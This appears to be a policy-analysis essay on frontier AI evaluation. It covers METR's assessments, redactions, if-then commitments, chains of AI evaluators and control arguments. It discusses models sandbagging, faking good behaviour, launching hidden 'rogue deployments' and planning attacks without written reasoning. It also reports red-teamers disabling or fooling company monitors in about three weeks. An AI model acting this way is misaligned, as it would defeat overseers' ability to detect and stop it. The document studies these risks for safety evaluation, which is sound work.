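Redaction is the more serious limitation so far. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose where important redactions were and describe in general terms what was missing. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be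 ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material had to be withheld for either purpose.

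Outside assessments don't always have this problem. METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about how its agents misbehave.

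Some of the secrecy could be avoided if a second assessor reviewed the unredacted evidence and published whether it agreed with the first, without revealing details. Readers would still have to trust the assessors, but they wouldn't have to rely on one organisation's reading of data that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether the new evidence is better

The new evidence has advantages over fixed tests. It covers the messy work that METR's and Anthropic's automated tasks leave out, and the pace of progress has no maximum score. It can also reveal effects that tests of a single model miss. In September, METR doubted that Mythos 5.1 could drastically accelerate research, but by November it thought AI was probably responsible for most of a twofold speed-up at the same company. Both judgments can be right, because a company can use many imperfect models, including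 unreleased ones, on the parts of research they do well.

It is also harder for a model to hide its capabilities in daily use, because it would have to underperform across thousands of ordinary tasks instead of a few that it recognised as tests. The exception is work whose quality is hard to judge, where underperformance might go unnoticed.

When developers rely on judgment instead of benchmarks, the biggest loss is objectivity. Two people who run the same benchmark should get roughly the same result, even if it is misleading, but they may disagree about whether a model is "close to" replacing a senior researcher. Anthropic's employees also have a stake in the answer, since a finding of danger could slow their work, while a finding of rapid progress could impress investors. These opposing incentives don't necessarily cancel out.

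The evidence also arrives slowly. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had in mid-July came out in early November, nearly four months later, whereas an automated test can give a result on a new model within days. The time horizons METR measures have recently been doubling in about four months.

The new methods also suit AI research unusually well, because developers do AI research every day and can watch their own models affect it. AI companies don't develop biological weapons, so their staff can't watch a model start to replace experts in that work. To assess the biological weapons threat, Anthropic still relies on proxy tasks and specialists' ratings of the model's advice, even though its models have passed most of the automated tests.

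## Whether today's evaluation capacity carries over to stronger systems

To test a model, evaluators need tasks, human baselines, software to run the tests, threat models, trained staff and access to the model. Legal powers help if a developer refuses access. Tasks stop being useful soonest, because models learn to solve them. Most of the other components depend less on the models' capabilities.

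### How long each component lasts

| Component | What wears it out | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Task sets | Models solve nearly every task | Months |
| Human baselines | Tasks become too long or too hard for people | As long as people can do the tasks, and will do them without AI |
| Testing software | Models learn to escape it or tamper with it | Years, with constant repairs |
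| Threat models | Models find routes to harm that nobody considered | Years for known routes |
| Trained staff | Models do things that the staff can't follow | Years, if staff can change jobs |
| Access agreements | Companies change their minds | As long as companies agree |
| Legal powers | Governments repeal them or don't use them | Decades, unless the law names particular tests |

METR's recent experience shows how quickly a task suite can become too easy to measure stronger systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced an enlarged suite in January, with 73 new tasks and 53 revised ones. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

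Human baselines can fail even where people can still do the work. METR used to run randomised trials comparing how long software developers took with and without AI, but it now considers this method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Many also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

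Testing software has carried over much better. METR built Vivaria in 2023 and has since moved to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AISI. When METR ran the new suite on both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 56 minutes on Vivaria and 57 on Inspect. METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at scale. Security needs more attention as models get better at hacking. METR's *Updates* mention two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

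Evaluation staff are in short supply, but their skills seem to transfer. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes a May 2026 statement by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, that independent evaluators felt "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. By August, METR had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. People who learned to get the most out of models in capability tests can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them, as METR staff have begun to do.

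Outside evaluators have much more access to models than in 2023, when ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4. METR has now studied internal models at four companies. Companies grant this access voluntarily, though, so they could end it when the results become inconvenient. A law giving a public body access to models would be more durable, but it would soon be out of date if it specified a benchmark and a pass mark.

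### The case that it is a foundation

Holden Karnofsky argued for starting with imperfect thresholds in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability, and will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, now works on the design of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so he is not a neutral judge of such commitments.

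People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they do. Committing to that response in advance gives evaluators a clear question to answer and lets developers know which protections to prepare, and by when. Anthropic, for example, said that several of its teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 standard in time. Those protections were ready when Anthropic needed them for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

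Karnofsky described this work as "experimenting and prototyping", and developers presented it similarly. OpenAI labelled its first framework "Beta", and Google DeepMind ended its own with a list of problems to address in later versions. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky argued that releasing early and improving through use might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. On this view, a test that stops being informative after a year was still worthwhile if its developers learned how to build a better one.

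He expected more emphasis on outside audits within one to two years, and thought regulators might be able to build on the tested practices after about two years. Audits have arrived roughly when he expected, though companies still set many of the terms.

The foundation case is weaker on whether models can help test their successors. Models are already useful for searching for flaws and for some grading, though shared mistakes limit this. Designing a good test takes more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can narrowly meet METR's standard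 without being worth using. If the trend continues, models may soon produce useful designs, but somebody will still have to judge whether a test leaves out the most dangerous ability.

Karnofsky also conceded that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low. He thought that if progress was fast enough to produce extremely dangerous systems within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready. Progress has been fast, so this last concession matters more now than it did in 2024.

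### The case that it is a dead end

Critics argue that evaluators have become skilled at supporting an argument that will stop holding, namely that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this argument but that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Tests built to support it can become outdated within months. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

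Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, predicted in the same early 2025 article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about some of the most important ones, because an inability argument fails once a developer can't support it. Within about a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added precautions in biology, and OpenAI had also added them in cybersecurity. Neither company had proof of danger, but they could no longer rule it out.

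Other inability arguments lasted longer than predicted. In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. In September, Anthropic still argued that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed for a novel biological weapon. Inability arguments are failing one at a time, so developers can still use some of them while they prepare replacements.

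Another objection is that evaluations make people feel safer than they should. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that incentives favour less helpful evaluations, that people easily misread the results, and that inaction becomes normal. If evaluators keep publishing worrying results and no one acts, the next one may get less attention. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI system appeared to behave deceptively. Models have since appeared to do so, and the author wants developers to pause as though they had made that commitment.

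That complaint about how easily standards drift is fair, but it doesn't show that written commitments are useless. Nobody made these commitments in 2020, and developers have added protections under some of the commitments they did make. However, adding a classifier costs a developer much less than pausing, and no developer's record so far shows that a capability test alone would make it accept a long, expensive delay.

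Some critics would reverse the burden of proof. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that developers should have to prove beyond a shadow of doubt that their work won't kill everyone, because experts in the field can't agree on the basic facts. No capability test could meet that standard, as Karnofsky's own concession implies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to do when the evidence is unclear. If-then commitments usually let development continue until there are warning signs, while the critic would halt it until developers prove it is safe.

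Barnett and Thiergart warn that if AI systems automate AI research, capabilities might grow too fast for human evaluators to keep up, and people might no longer understand the research well enough to know what to test for. Even durable components such as good staff and full access would then be much less useful. They still value evaluations as shared reference points for decisions about regulation and the pace of development, but they object to making them the main way of ensuring safety.

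### A chain of evaluators

If people can't evaluate a superhuman system directly, they might be able to work up to it in steps. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this bootstrapping in *Safety Cases*. People use trusted AI systems to develop slightly stronger ones, check those, and repeat, so that no single step goes far beyond what they have already tested.

Errors accumulate with each step. If each step is sound with probability p, given that all earlier steps were sound, the chance that all n steps are sound is pⁿ.

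| Chance that each step is sound | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If every such release counted as a step, ten steps would take about two years.

Halving the size of each step helps only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half. Ten steps with a 5% risk of failure each have about a 60% chance of all succeeding, and so do twenty steps with a 2.5% risk each.

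Independent checks can do more. If a separate check catches 80% of unsound steps in time to redo them properly, the risk per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten steps are sound rises from 60% to 90%. But if the check shares a blind spot with the original evaluator that covers 60% of possible failures, it can catch at most 40% of them. The risk per step is then at least 3%, and the chance that all ten steps are sound is at most about 74%. A second AI evaluator with similar training may therefore add little. Checks of a different kind, such as training a model to reveal hidden abilities or having an outside team inspect the developer's records, are more likely to catch what the first evaluator missed.

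A direct check is better still, because it can remove the dependence on earlier steps. If people can confirm after the fifth step that the current evaluator is sound, without relying on any earlier evaluator, only the five later steps still have to hold, and the chance that they all do is 77%. A program can independently confirm that an exploit works, but nobody has a comparable check on whether an evaluator honestly reported everything it found.

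The calculation could be too pessimistic. If the main danger is a single flaw in the method, the first few steps may reveal it, and if they don't, the later steps are probably more than 95% reliable. An unsound evaluation also does no harm if the model it approved happens to be safe. But a misaligned evaluator might deliberately approve a misaligned successor, and that one bad step could ruin all the later ones.

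### From ruling out abilities to testing safeguards

An intermediate view is that developers should use capability evaluations to decide when to add safeguards, rather than to prove models harmless. Evaluators then test the safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that this is a move from claiming "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to claiming that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. The second claim is a control argument, which depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

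To test the monitors and restrictions placed on a model, evaluators assume that the model wants to cause harm, and a red team looks for ways it could get past these safeguards. This removes one major difficulty, since evaluators don't need to know whether the model really has bad intentions.

Clymer and colleagues show how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. Suppose that each harmful attempt succeeds with probability s, that the developer catches it with probability c, and that otherwise it fails unnoticed and the model tries again. If the developer shuts the system down after the first attempt it catches, the chance that the model succeeds first is

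s / (s + c)

If 1% of a model's attempts succeed and the developer catches 49%, the model has a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If the developer catches only 9%, the chance rises to 10%. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the risk fivefold even when the model is equally capable. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but a model might learn about the safeguards from failures that nobody noticed. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

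METR has tried this kind of testing on real safeguards. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. METR also concluded that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks. A developer can fix weaknesses like these, but once a model gains a dangerous capability, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability.

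Control arguments also hold only up to some level of capability. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work. A later model that could plan an attack without writing anything down would be harder to catch. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that a red team's best attack is a guide to the model's best attack only while the team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks. Evaluators would therefore still have to test capabilities, but they would be testing whether a model can beat a particular set of safeguards, which developers can strengthen.

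The timing of the tests also has to change. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that developers use powerful models internally before release, so a test just before release comes too late to inform that use. METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to evaluate misalignment than tests of one model at its launch. Company-wide assessments can cover the monitors, the staff's use of agents and several models at once.

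### What has to replace inability

Once a model can cause serious harm and might get past its safeguards, the case for using it has to rest on trustworthiness (the claim that it reliably won't cause harm) or deference. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers judging the model to be safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument roughly in order as models improve.

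| Argument | What evaluators have to test | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Whether the model can do the dangerous task at all | The model gains the ability |
| Control | Whether anyone can get past the safeguards | The model becomes better at attacks than the red team |
| Trustworthiness | Whether the model behaves well when it could do harm | The model fakes good behaviour, or real use differs too much from the tests |
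| Deference | Whether the AI advisers are competent and honest | People can no longer check the advisers' honesty |

Clymer and colleagues rated capability evaluations as strong in how soon developers could use them and how much confidence they could give, but weak in how well they apply to very powerful systems. This is because a system able to do half of all intellectual work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities, so a developer could show that it was harmless only by making it much less useful.

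Developers can combine an argument that a model is unlikely to attempt serious harm with an argument that an attempt would probably fail. If there is a 10% chance that the model ever makes an attempt, and a 2% chance that it would then succeed before anyone caught it, the risk of catastrophe is 0.2%. That is twice the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of a possible limit, but far lower than the 10% or 2% that either argument would support alone. Developers can estimate the 2% from red-team tests. The 10% is much harder to justify, because a model that recognises a test can behave well just to pass it.

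Developers could support a trustworthiness argument by showing that the model isn't faking good behaviour while it waits for a chance to misbehave, or by reading from its internal activity whether it believes its actions are safe. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that strong versions of both would probably need major research advances. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are a step in that direction, but nobody has shown that they reliably reveal everything a model knows about its own actions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned that there were no well-established methods for any of the arguments that would replace inability arguments, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed those methods.

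If people deferred to AI advisers, they would no longer have to judge work they can't understand. It should be fairly easy to establish that the advisers are competent, by testing them on questions with known answers. Establishing that they are honest on questions nobody else can answer depends on unfinished research into whether AI systems can be trusted. A developer that defers before completing that research would be relying on one AI system's assessment that another is safe, without having established that the first is honest.
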